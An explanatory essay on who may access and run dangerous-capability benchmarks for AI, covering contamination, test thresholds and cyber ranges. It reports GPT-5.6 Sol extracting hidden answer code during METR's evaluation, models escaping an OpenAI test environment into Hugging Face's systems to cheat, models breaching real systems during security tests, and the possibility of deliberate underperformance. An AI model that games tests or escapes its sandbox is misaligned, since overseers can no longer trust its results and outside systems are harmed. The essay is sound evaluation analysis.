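# Who may see and run tests for dangerous AI capabilities

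## What are dangerous-capability benchmarks, and what does access to them mean?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, even if the model would not choose to do it. Many of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a grading method. Benchmarks let people compare models or follow one model over time. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) considers damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Its list of abilities that could lead to such damage includes breaking into computer systems, acquiring weapons and building new AI systems.

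Developers, the companies that train the models, use the results when they decide whether and how to release a model. At least six developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have published safety frameworks that name the capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A threshold indicator is a test result that people agree in advance to treat as the sign of such a capability, and choosing a good one is hard.

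The tasks are often harmless because they test a skill without including its dangerous use. In biology, experts wrote tasks for *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) by changing one thing in a laboratory protocol, such as an incubation temperature, so that the experiment would clearly fail. The model gets the protocol and the bad result, and has to name the error. Finding out why an experiment failed is useful to any biologist, and a beginner working on a pathogen would struggle to do it.

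The usual exercise in computer security is "capture the flag". The test designer sets up a practice server with a flaw, such as a login form that doesn't check its input, and hides a short string of text that a model can reach by exploiting the flaw. The model passes if it returns the string. The Forum cautions in its report that these exercises cover only limited aspects of real attacks.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, tested models' ability to do AI research with the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set quality with as little training as possible. It ran 18 models through 153 attempts, some lasting eight days. A model that does this kind of work well at a larger scale could speed up the development of more dangerous models.

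Alignment evaluations, not dangerous-capability benchmarks, measure whether a model behaves well. They might check whether a model resists being shut down or gives in to a malicious user. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, for instance when it obediently helps someone do harm.

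Confusing a model's willingness to do a task with its ability to do it can ruin a measurement. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents three biology tasks. One of them, Screening Evasion, involves designing DNA fragments that a DNA supplier's safety checks would miss. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused it every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview mostly complied and averaged 0.78 out of 1, compared with 0.22 for human experts. The refusals are good behavior, but they don't show whether GPT-5.4 could have done the task.

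### Who takes part

ABC-Bench is an example of who is usually involved. The benchmark author, the group that writes the tasks and the grading, is mainly SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Its funders include Sentinel Bio and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The developers Anthropic and OpenAI have reported results on its tasks in the documents they publish about their models.

An external evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that tests the model. For example, METR (2026), a nonprofit, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do similar work. The public has to rely on the resulting warnings, usually without seeing the test.

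One organization can hold several of these roles. Most leading firms now run their own private biosecurity evaluations, as *BioTIER* (2026) notes, so the company that trains a model may also grade it. A developer can also be a funder. OpenAI, for example, paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and received most of its problems.

The model itself counts as a party because models now act on the tests they take. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer to a task. METR was estimating the length, in human working time, of software tasks the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if the model's cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR regarded neither number as robust.

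In July 2026, models in another OpenAI evaluation broke out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, relayed by CSIS, the models obtained information that helped them cheat. It is disputed whether they reached an answer key. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) notes that an independent investigation found the attack was aimed at the scoring system.

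### Eight kinds of access to a test

"Access to a benchmark" bundles together at least eight permissions, and an agreement can grant some of them without the rest.

1. *Seeing the task descriptions.* Anyone can read in the ABC-Bench paper what Screening Evasion involves in general terms.
2. *Seeing the questions.* This means the exact wording. Human test-takers need it as well as models: in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), participants saw questions from several biology benchmarks and had to agree not to share them outside the study.
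3. *Seeing the answer key*, meaning the correct answers or the grading code. Some tests have no key worth hiding. In the nanoGPT speedrun the grade is simply how well the training went.
4. *Running the test.* A developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has results for its own model on 107 of the 279 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, which outside experts wrote. (The other 172 need images.) Whoever runs a test on their own computers normally holds the questions too, although an author could instead run it for them and send back only a score.
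5. *Running it without limit.* One run before release gives a measurement. A run every night gives the developer something to steer by.
6. *Training on it.* Some authors rule this out by contract. The terms for the restricted part of *BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical safety benchmark, forbid using the material to make models more capable.
7. *Seeing item-by-item results.* These reveal far more than a total. Suppose a test has 100 true-or-false questions. A developer that submits "true" throughout and sees which items came out right has the whole answer key after one run. With only the total to go on, it could change one answer at a time and watch the total move, but that simple method takes about 100 runs.
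8. *Publishing the results.* In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that this had happened, and did.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) published two paired example tasks and restricts access to the full set of 107. *BioDisclose* requires applicants for its sensitive material to state a research purpose, an affiliation and a plan for handling the data. They may not pass the material on, and may get only the smallest subset their research needs.

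### Access to the model

All eight permissions concern the test. The developer, which holds the model, separately decides how much access to it an evaluator gets. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the text it writes while working toward an answer. Other arrangements range from querying a finished product to inspecting a model's internals. A developer could give an evaluator extensive access to the model without ever seeing a question from the evaluator's test, or hold a complete copy of the test while giving outsiders no access to the model.

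Evaluators want this access largely for elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, computing time or extra training to get a model to show the most it can do. Elicitation can raise scores a lot. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes how two OpenAI researchers raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public portion of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, from 13.3% to 38.3% without changing the model. They changed two settings in the software around it, so that the model kept its private reasoning from one action to the next and the software condensed older material instead of cutting it off.

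On a dangerous-capability test, a gap like that could make a dangerous model appear safe. Refusals can also hide ability, so some developers keep "low-refusal" versions of their models for testing, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Readers of a published score can seldom judge how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. Angulo and colleagues audited evaluation documents and found that only 13% reported the elicitation budget.

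### Two reasons for secrecy

One reason to keep a test secret is to keep its scores valid. Angulo and colleagues compare two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through it and the other after seeing the answer key. Nobody can tell from the scores which student saw the key.

The equivalent for AI is contamination, which occurs when a model is exposed to test items or answers, in training or during the test, and its score changes without a change in the ability the test is meant to measure. This can happen unintentionally. Developers collect training text from the web, where many benchmarks are posted, and users paste test questions into chatbots whose conversations may become training data, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

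Owen and Bye (2026) ran into contamination while they were still writing up their results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. Their test, from the research group Epoch AI, required GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique as good as SDPO, which was described in a paper neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the paper's gain. Newer models then came out whose training data probably included the paper, and one of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score. Astra didn't mention SDPO in its account of its method, but it had searched the starting code for that name, and Owen and Bye attributed its score mostly to memory.

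Hill-climbing, which means trying changes to a model and keeping those that raise a test score, can distort the score even if no test item enters the training data. People also do it to the software around a model. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), AI agents tuned the software that connects a model to Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks, while the model stayed fixed. The comparison system, Codex-Goal, ran all 89 tasks in every round. Some changes found this way will be real improvements and others will help only on those 89 tasks, and more runs on the same tasks won't show which are which.

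A held-out set is a set of fresh test tasks that the developer does not get, so it cannot have fitted its models to them. Researchers also use held-out sets in their own experiments. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports how its agents did on held-out benchmarks, including programming contests scored on private results.

Keeping test questions private has limits, though. Angulo and colleagues identify five ways answers can reach a model, and argue that a private test set blocks only one. Their example is a private genomics benchmark whose questions never leaked, but whose author had written them from published case reports that were already on the web.

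Secrecy also doesn't prevent saturation, the point at which leading models score so high that a test no longer tells them apart. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives the example of SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, on which Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. Near the top, errors in the benchmark start to matter more than differences between models. In ImageNet's validation set, a standard image-recognition test, about 6% of the labels are wrong or ambiguous. Once a test is saturated, a harder one is needed. Laurent and colleagues built LABBench2 after models had nearly saturated parts of its predecessor, and accuracy dropped by 26 to 46 percentage points.

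The other reason for secrecy is the information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. A question about a dangerous procedure may teach part of it. Shevlane and colleagues add that others could train models on a dangerous-capability dataset, and that a published result can do harm just by showing that something is possible.

Keeping scores valid and containing hazards can require different rules. Liu and colleagues left the Screening Evasion prompt out of their paper, yet AI firms run the task on their own models. That makes sense if the aim is to keep the prompt from malicious strangers, since a firm testing its model before release is not one. If the aim were to keep scores valid, the firms would be the ones to keep the prompt from, because they could train on it or tune their models against it.

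The answer to Epoch AI's test, by contrast, is a published paper about training AI models, which people can read without any danger. It only had to stay out of the tested model's training data. Once a model has trained on the paper, Owen and Bye lose little by publishing the whole test and building the next round on a newer paper. The Screening Evasion prompt can't be retired that way, because it could still help someone get dangerous DNA past a supplier's checks long after every leading model had solved it.

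## When does a score on a hard test signal a dangerous capability?

Access to a test only matters if somebody would act on the result. In 2024 the researcher Luca Righetti argued that the biology tests of the time couldn't justify costly action, however well a model scored. A model that failed them was probably safe, but passing them was only weak evidence that a model was dangerous.

Righetti asks the reader to imagine running an AI company and wondering whether its latest model could help terrorists make a deadly flu virus. Models already score in the top 1% on the Biology Olympiad, but skeptics reply that such questions only test what anyone could look up. So the company turns to questions that a web search won't answer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had experts write such a set, and the best models did as well as biology PhD students who had web access and spent an hour on each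 question. Skeptics reply that knowing facts about viruses isn't the same as getting an experiment to work. The company then tries a test on fixing failed laboratory procedures. The models of the time did far worse on it than PhD researchers, so the company releases its model.

A year later a new model passes that test too. Skeptics point out that a layperson might not know what to ask the model, or might lack the manual skills to follow its advice, so the company needs another test, this time in a real laboratory. A failure at any step would have been reassuring, but each pass only led to a demand for a harder test. Righetti feared that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to act on. He proposed writing much harder tests early and agreeing in advance which results would justify action.

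Anthropic ended up in much the position he described. In a February explanation of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick, easy-to-run biology tests. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests alone weren't enough to show that it was high. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such trials take so long that more powerful models are released before the trials finish.

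### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to quantify the asymmetry. Suppose a developer thinks, before any testing, that its new model has a 10% chance of having some dangerous capability. Imagine 1,000 such models, of which 100 have the capability and 900 don't.

Suppose that, out of 100 capable models and 900 incapable ones, 99% of the capable models and 60% of the incapable ones pass an easy test. Then 99 capable models and 540 incapable ones pass, so a model that passes has a 15% chance (99 in 639) of being capable. One capable model and 360 incapable ones fail, so a model that fails has a 0.3% chance of being capable.

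If 100 models have a dangerous capability and 900 don't, and 70% of the capable models but only 2% of the incapable ones pass a hard test, then 70 capable and 18 incapable models pass. A model that passes therefore has an 80% chance of being capable. The other 30 capable and 882 incapable models fail, so a model that fails has a 3% chance of being capable.

| Test | Capable models that pass | Incapable models that pass | Chance of the capability after a pass | Chance after a fail |
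|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 60% | 15% | 0.3% |
| Hard | 70% | 2% | 80% | 3% |

The easy test is a rule-out test, because failing it is good evidence that the capability is absent. The hard test is a rule-in test, because passing it is good evidence that the capability is present. Neither test can replace the other. A developer who ran only the hard test could never get the estimated risk below 3%, more than ten times the estimate after a fail on the easy test. If a model passes the easy test and then fails the hard one, the estimate is about 5%, assuming the two tests don't err for the same reasons. Whether 5% is low enough depends on how bad the harm would be.

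The starting estimate also matters. If models have improved enough that 50% is a better starting estimate than 10%, a pass on the hard test raises the probability that a model has the dangerous capability to 97%, but a fail still leaves it at 23%. A fail on the same test therefore becomes less reassuring as models improve.

A test can rule in a dangerous capability only if models without that capability rarely pass it. Difficulty alone doesn't ensure this. Nearly all humans would fail obscure questions about viruses, but a model could answer them from memory and still be no help to someone in a laboratory. A question with a wrong answer key is also hard, but capable models fail it too.

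In practice, nobody knows the pass rates. To measure them, testers would need a set of models whose dangerous abilities they had already established by other means. Human test-takers are a rough substitute. Human experts scored poorly on ABC-Bench's Screening Evasion task, so a low score there is weak evidence that a model lacks an expert's skill. The pass rates also apply only if the test is new to the model, because repeated testing can raise scores without improving the ability.

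### From a threat to a number

Before a test score can signal a dangerous capability, someone has to choose a threat, a task that represents it, a cutoff score on that task, and a margin for error.

The threat model describes who might do what with the AI's help. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two biological and chemical threats that need different tests. The first concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, whom a model might help to produce a known kind of weapon. The second concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, for whom a model might replace one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a new weapon. To test for the first threat, evaluators need to see what beginners achieve with the model. They would learn little about the second threat this way, because the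 expert team already has the basic skills.

Righetti describes an ideal experiment on the threat from beginners. Non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor and half only the internet. Each would get $50,000, a secure laboratory fitted out like a garage, and perhaps three months. They would have to find the procedure, buy the equipment and learn the hands-on skills themselves. Righetti suggests using a defective virus to protect participants and leaving especially dangerous steps to a trusted team.

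AISI similarly made its computer security tests more realistic. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how it went from adapting public capture-the-flag puzzles to building its own "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks for practicing attacks. The puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and they poorly represented how defenders monitor a network.

Choosing the score is the most arbitrary step. Righetti asks whether it would be enough for 5% of participants to succeed, or whether it should take 50%. With 40 people in each group, 5% is two people. OpenAI once treated an expert rating of 8 out of 10 on written biology tasks as a sign of increased concern, and its researchers admitted that the number was fairly arbitrary. The results of the control group, which has only the internet, matter too. If most of that group succeeds, the world has a serious problem,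 but restricting the AI model won't solve it.

Part of the margin covers weak elicitation. Suppose that in the worked example, weak elicitation lowers the share of capable models that pass the easy test from 99% to 80%. Twenty capable models then fail alongside the 360 incapable ones, and the chance that a model that fails is dangerous rises from 0.3% to 5%. One precaution is to set the alarm below the dangerous score. If better elicitation could nearly triple a score, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, then a test where 60% meant danger would need an alarm at about 20%.

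The rest of the margin gives a company time to respond. AISI tracks the length of security tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long human experts need for them. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Suppose that 40-hour tasks mark the danger and a company needs six months to install safeguards. The alarm should then go off when models manage tasks of about 24 hours at the slower pace, or about 16 hours at the faster one. A company that still used its November threshold in February would have left itself too little time to install the safeguards.

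### Where to put the testing effort

Testers with a limited budget have to choose between testing for dangers slightly beyond what current models can do and testing for much worse ones. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this choice mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They put all dangers on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in their examples, and assume that the AI's true level rises over time. The tests' sensitivity at each level is the rate at which they detect a danger of that level in an AI that has reached it. The testers estimate the AI's level as the highest one at which any test has detected a danger.

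An AI can therefore cross a threshold unnoticed only if every test between the threshold and its true level misses. The chance of this is

P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du),

where r(u) is the sensitivity at level u and the integral runs from the threshold to the AI's true level. When the sensitivity is constant, the integral is just the sensitivity times the distance past the threshold.

In the first example, the threshold is at level 5 and one set of tests is four times as sensitive as the other. The weaker set has a sensitivity of 0.5 at all levels and still does fairly well, since the chance that an AI reaches level 10 undetected is e^(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%. Bova and colleagues then cut the sensitivity of both sets to 0.1 above level 6, as if the evaluators had lacked the resources to write harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing rises to about 40% for the weaker set and about 10% for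 the stronger one. If the threshold itself lies in the poorly tested range, both sets miss it more than 80% of the time.

Putting the good tests only above level 6 has a different drawback. The testers will probably still notice the crossing, but later. Until then they greatly underestimate the AI, so they may have no safeguards or policies ready when it becomes dangerous. Testing only near the current frontier fails too, because testers decide where to set the next tests partly from their last estimate. If that estimate was too low, they will set the next tests too low as well.

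Bova and colleagues advise splitting a fixed budget between tests for severe dangers and tests near the current frontier. They also warn against starting late, because a late starter has to spend more in less time and has a shorter trend to use in choosing what to test. Competition makes this worse, because companies in a hurry to release tend to stop paying for new tests just as the dangers become more severe.

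The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues found it hard to work out sensitivities for real evaluations. They also assume that a test never detects a danger that isn't there, which makes every test a perfect rule-in test. This leaves out the problem Righetti started from. If a pass can be a false alarm, the highest level at which some test "detected" danger is a poor estimate, because one bad test near the top of the scale would set it. This is a reason to spend part of the budget for severe tests on keeping incapable models from passing.

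### What companies treat as a trigger

Magic, a company that builds AI for writing software, chose a very simple trigger. It committed to putting a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations in place once its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public benchmark of programming-contest problems. A score of 50% doesn't show that a model is dangerous, and a programming score is little direct evidence about biological weapons. But the trigger only leads to more tests, so a false alarm does little harm. If the public questions were in a model's training data and raised its score, the tests would only start earlier.

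The large developers define their thresholds by what a model could do in the world, and then judge whether the test results show that it has reached them. OpenAI's highest level for computer security is "Critical", and *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach it. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Or it could devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, from start to finish, when given only a general goal.

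On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, its unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and expert judgment. It tightened security, paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements, and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent.

If a company acts whenever it "cannot rule out" a capability, the 15% after an easy test in the worked example is enough, whereas a company that acts only when it has shown that the capability is present needs the 80% after a hard test. The easy tests that Righetti criticized can therefore support a "cannot rule out" trigger, though the company will often take precautions for a model that turns out not to need them.

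Anthropic used to work in a similar way. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to release a model if the model was far enough from the capability thresholds or the stronger safeguards were in place. In the current version, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic admits that it can't give much detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends instead that developers make a strong overall argument for safety.

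Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is far removed from a test score. Anthropic will consider it met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI's own contribution, and looks set to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, the doubled rate would be an 81-fold gain. No benchmark measures this directly, so Anthropic has to compare the trend with what it would have expected without much help from AI, and careful people could disagree about that.

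The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gave test scores a more definite role. The company planned "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold low enough to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of testing. This provides a time margin like the one in the 40-hour example. If progress sped up, the company could test more often or move the threshold.

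### The December 2026 network test

AISI published the clearest recent example of a hard test on December 1, 2026. Its earlier ranges were much easier. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the model then finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and solved AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. AISI described both ranges as small, undefended networks that the model attacks from a foothold inside. Their designers had also planted weaknesses for a model to find.

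AISI then spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps on a range called Zero Energy. The network follows many of the practices that experts recommend for defense, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to remain unsolved for much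 longer.

The test doesn't show what a member of the public could get the models to do, because AISI switched off their safeguards, which is right for measuring what the models can do. No defenders were watching the network, whereas in a real company somebody might notice an intruder during those 15 hours and shut it out. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, its failures show that the access wasn't enough on its own, but the network was still easier to break into than its design suggests.

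The number of runs can also mislead. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is above about 78%. But because all twelve attacks were on the same network, they are much weaker evidence of how the model would do on another. One attempt on each of twelve different networks would have been better evidence of a general ability, but those networks would have been far more expensive to build.

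Even so, the result closely fits one part of OpenAI's definition of "Critical": a complete attack on a well-protected target without human help. AISI considers that its results support the rating for both models. OpenAI had raised the possibility in August and rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" at launch, about two weeks before AISI published, so AISI's results did not trigger that rating. They added confirmation from outside the company, on a test that the previous generation of models had failed completely.

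Other tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much its results depend on the choice of test. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark. The security company Irregular had it look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives its success rates as 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Irregular's test can therefore still measure improvement beyond GPT-6 Astra, but ExploitBench can't.

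Both models did better on Irregular's hard challenges than on its medium ones. People's sense of what is difficult evidently doesn't match what is difficult for these models. This complicates arranging tests on a single scale of danger, as Bova and colleagues do, or using results on the medium tests to decide whether to run the hard ones.

### Objections to thresholds based on tests

Tests can miss dangerous capabilities. Testers may fail to draw out what a model can do, or nobody may have written a test for the ability that matters. A model that recognizes a test might also do badly on purpose. These problems make a low score less trustworthy but matter little for a high one, because a model can hide a skill it has more easily than fake one it lacks. It can still cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when METR tested it. It therefore makes sense to require much more evidence before declaring a model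 safe than before taking precautions.

Evaluators can also learn from events that no one designed as a test. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that in the summer of 2026, models built by four companies (OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic) got into real computer systems while taking security tests. They mostly used basic methods, such as logging in with exposed credentials. These incidents would not have shown up in a benchmark score, but they are evidence about what the models can do outside the test environment.

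Another objection is that a high score doesn't show real-world harm. AISI has acknowledged that its ranges lack the active defenders and defensive tools of a well-protected network, and that they impose no penalty for setting off alerts. Software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but Martin wrote in late September that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a forecast of damage. How much harm follows also depends on who can use the model, which safeguards are on and how quickly defenders respond. But a threshold indicator is useful only if it comes before the harm. If companies waited for a rise in attacks, they would install safeguards after attackers already had the capability. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not wait for such a rise before treating the progress of these models as a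 change in the risks that every organization faces (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026).

The same objection is stronger in biology. AISI can let a model attack a complete simulated network, but nobody can let a model's users make and release a dangerous virus. Biology tests therefore have to be less realistic, and a pass will leave more doubt about whether the model is dangerous. Some of that doubt may be misplaced, because skeptics often cite hands-on laboratory skills as the remaining barrier, and many people learn those as students. A group without those skills could look for someone who has them.

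The last objection is that companies revise their thresholds once their models get close, and Anthropic is the main example. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's old policy listed the safeguards each capability level would require and included a commitment to pause development. The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It doesn't commit to following the industry recommendations alone. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic released four more versions by July, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) describes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

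Anthropic gives several reasons for the February change. Its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it expected. When it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one, it put the safeguards in place anyway, but it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act when it was uncertain itself. Some of the measures planned for higher levels might also be impossible for one company to carry out alone, and Anthropic preferred to say so before its models reached those levels.

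The point about ambiguity is fair, because a threshold that nobody can measure doesn't bind anyone, but it supports better tests more than looser commitments. When dangers are rising steadily but are still below the threshold, Bova and colleagues suggest that testers register new tests in advance, along with the results they would expect if their current estimates were right and if they were too low. A company could do the same with its thresholds by publishing the test, the score and the consequence before it trains the model. It could still change its mind, but people would see that it had. Anthropic (2026) already posts a marked-up comparison with new versions of its policy, so outsiders can find every change in the wording of a threshold. They have no such record for the evaluations used to decide whether a model has crossed it, because Anthropic doesn't fix those in advance.

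## How does a developer's contact with a test change what its score means?

Publishing a threshold in advance ties a company to a score. But a developer's contact with the test can move the score while the model's dangerous ability stays the same. The developer might train the model on the test items or on close copies of them. Or it might test many versions of the model and keep the one whose score it likes. (Models also sometimes find answers during a test, whatever the developer did beforehand.)

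A rule against one of these practices doesn't stop the others. If the test's author withholds the items, the developer can't train on them, but it can still train on close copies, which it can write or collect without seeing the items. A developer that receives only a total score can still use that score to choose among versions of its model.

### Training on the items

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied memorization by training small language models from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. With 10 copies or fewer, the models did about as badly as models that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, their scores rose sharply to near the maximum.

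Schaeffer and colleagues then changed either the wording of the problems or the numbers in them. Either change brought the scores back to nearly zero. The models had memorized text and learned no mathematics they could apply to a slightly different problem.

The figure of 100 copies may not hold for leading models. The largest model in the experiment had 344 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies but lost the advantage faster when they trained on more fresh text.

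Developers can also add test items later, in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model fine-tuned on 15,000 ordinary examples averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. Fine-tuning on 10,000 ordinary examples and three copies of all six benchmarks raised the average to 53.3%, while fine-tuning on 1.2 million ordinary examples raised it to 61.2%. About 3,700 contaminated examples therefore produced more than half the improvement that came from over a million additional ordinary ones.

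Rewording the test items is a reasonable check for memorization, but a model can pass that check and still have an inflated score if it trained on material that resembles the test closely enough.

### Training on close copies

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls a training example a "semantic duplicate" of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item, even if the wording is completely different. For example, one item in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The published training data of the model Olmo 3 contained a differently written function that does the same thing.

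Spiesberger and colleagues found such duplicates in Olmo 3's data for every item in MBPP and 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems. Olmo's developers had tried to remove test material, but the usual filters look for matching strings of text, and no single filter caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

To measure the effect, they split MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, into halves of 125 items. They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half and then tested it on both. Accuracy on the half without duplicates rose from 66% to as much as 88%, about the same as on the half with them. Accuracy on TrueDetective, another benchmark of detective puzzles, stayed at around 28%. The model had apparently become better at MuSR puzzles without becoming better at detective puzzles in general. (TrueDetective is weak evidence for this, since 28% is barely above guessing and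 the puzzles may have been too hard to show any improvement.)

That experiment used a high rate of duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated a rate from real training data of four duplicates of each item per 10,000 training examples, and at that rate the gain on the other half was still 10 to 11 points. The effect varied between benchmarks. Duplicates barely helped on a test of logic puzzles, but duplicates of MBPP also raised the score on a related programming test from 55% to 67%, which looks more like real learning.

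A held-out set can show that a model memorized particular questions, but not whether its skill extends beyond the test's style of question. Suppose an author writes 200 questions in the same style, gives 100 to the developer and keeps 100 secret. If the developer trains the model on copies of the open questions, its score on the secret ones may rise too. The two scores would then match, and comparing them would not reveal the effect of the training.

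LABBench2's questions about altered laboratory protocols would be easy to imitate, because a developer could generate thousands of altered protocols from published ones. A model trained on them might get better at spotting planted errors but not at explaining real failures, or it might improve at both. Only a different test of the same ability could distinguish these outcomes. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a control benchmark from the same field alongside each score, and choosing one on which the model scores well above chance.

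### A trend on private tasks only

METR estimates how long a task AI models can complete, partly by using tasks that are online. If models had trained on those tasks, the trend in these estimates could look steeper than it is. Someone who wrote a task for HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks, checked for this in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*.

Extending the original 2025 trend forward gave a date before 2030 for models completing month-long tasks, or before 2028 if the trend started from GPT-4o. Using only tasks that METR had labeled fully private, the contributor got mid-2030 and mid-2029. These forecasts are old, and only the gap between the two sets of dates matters here. The private tasks gave later dates, as contamination would produce, but the gap is fairly small.

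It could also be chance. Only 32 of the paper's 170 tasks were private HCAST tasks, and a co-author replied that cutting the sample that much makes the error bars about 2.3 times wider. With those tasks alone, METR's 80% interval for the date ran from early 2026 to mid-2047. The contributor's first version gave much later dates because the filter also removed the easiest tasks, which were private too. Without them, the oldest models had no successes to measure, so the trend rested on two years of data instead of six.

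So the reanalysis neither shows nor rules out that public tasks distorted METR's trend. METR's author wished for 170 good private tasks, but there hadn't been time to make them. METR had already spent more than $150,000 measuring how long humans take to do the existing tasks.

### Choosing among versions

A developer can inflate a score without training on anything related to the test. Suppose a developer has 20 equally good versions of a model, each of which would get 50% right on an unlimited supply of test items. On a test of 100 such items, each version's score will usually differ from 50% by chance. The standard error, the typical size of that difference, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points.

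On average, the best of 20 such scores is 1.87 standard errors above the true value, and the worst is equally far below it. The best version will therefore score about 59% and the worst about 41%, even though all 20 are equally capable. The table shows the average best score for other cases.

| Versions tested | 100 items | 400 items | 1,600 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 56% | 53% | 51% |
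| 20 | 59% | 55% | 52% |
| 100 | 63% | 56% | 53% |

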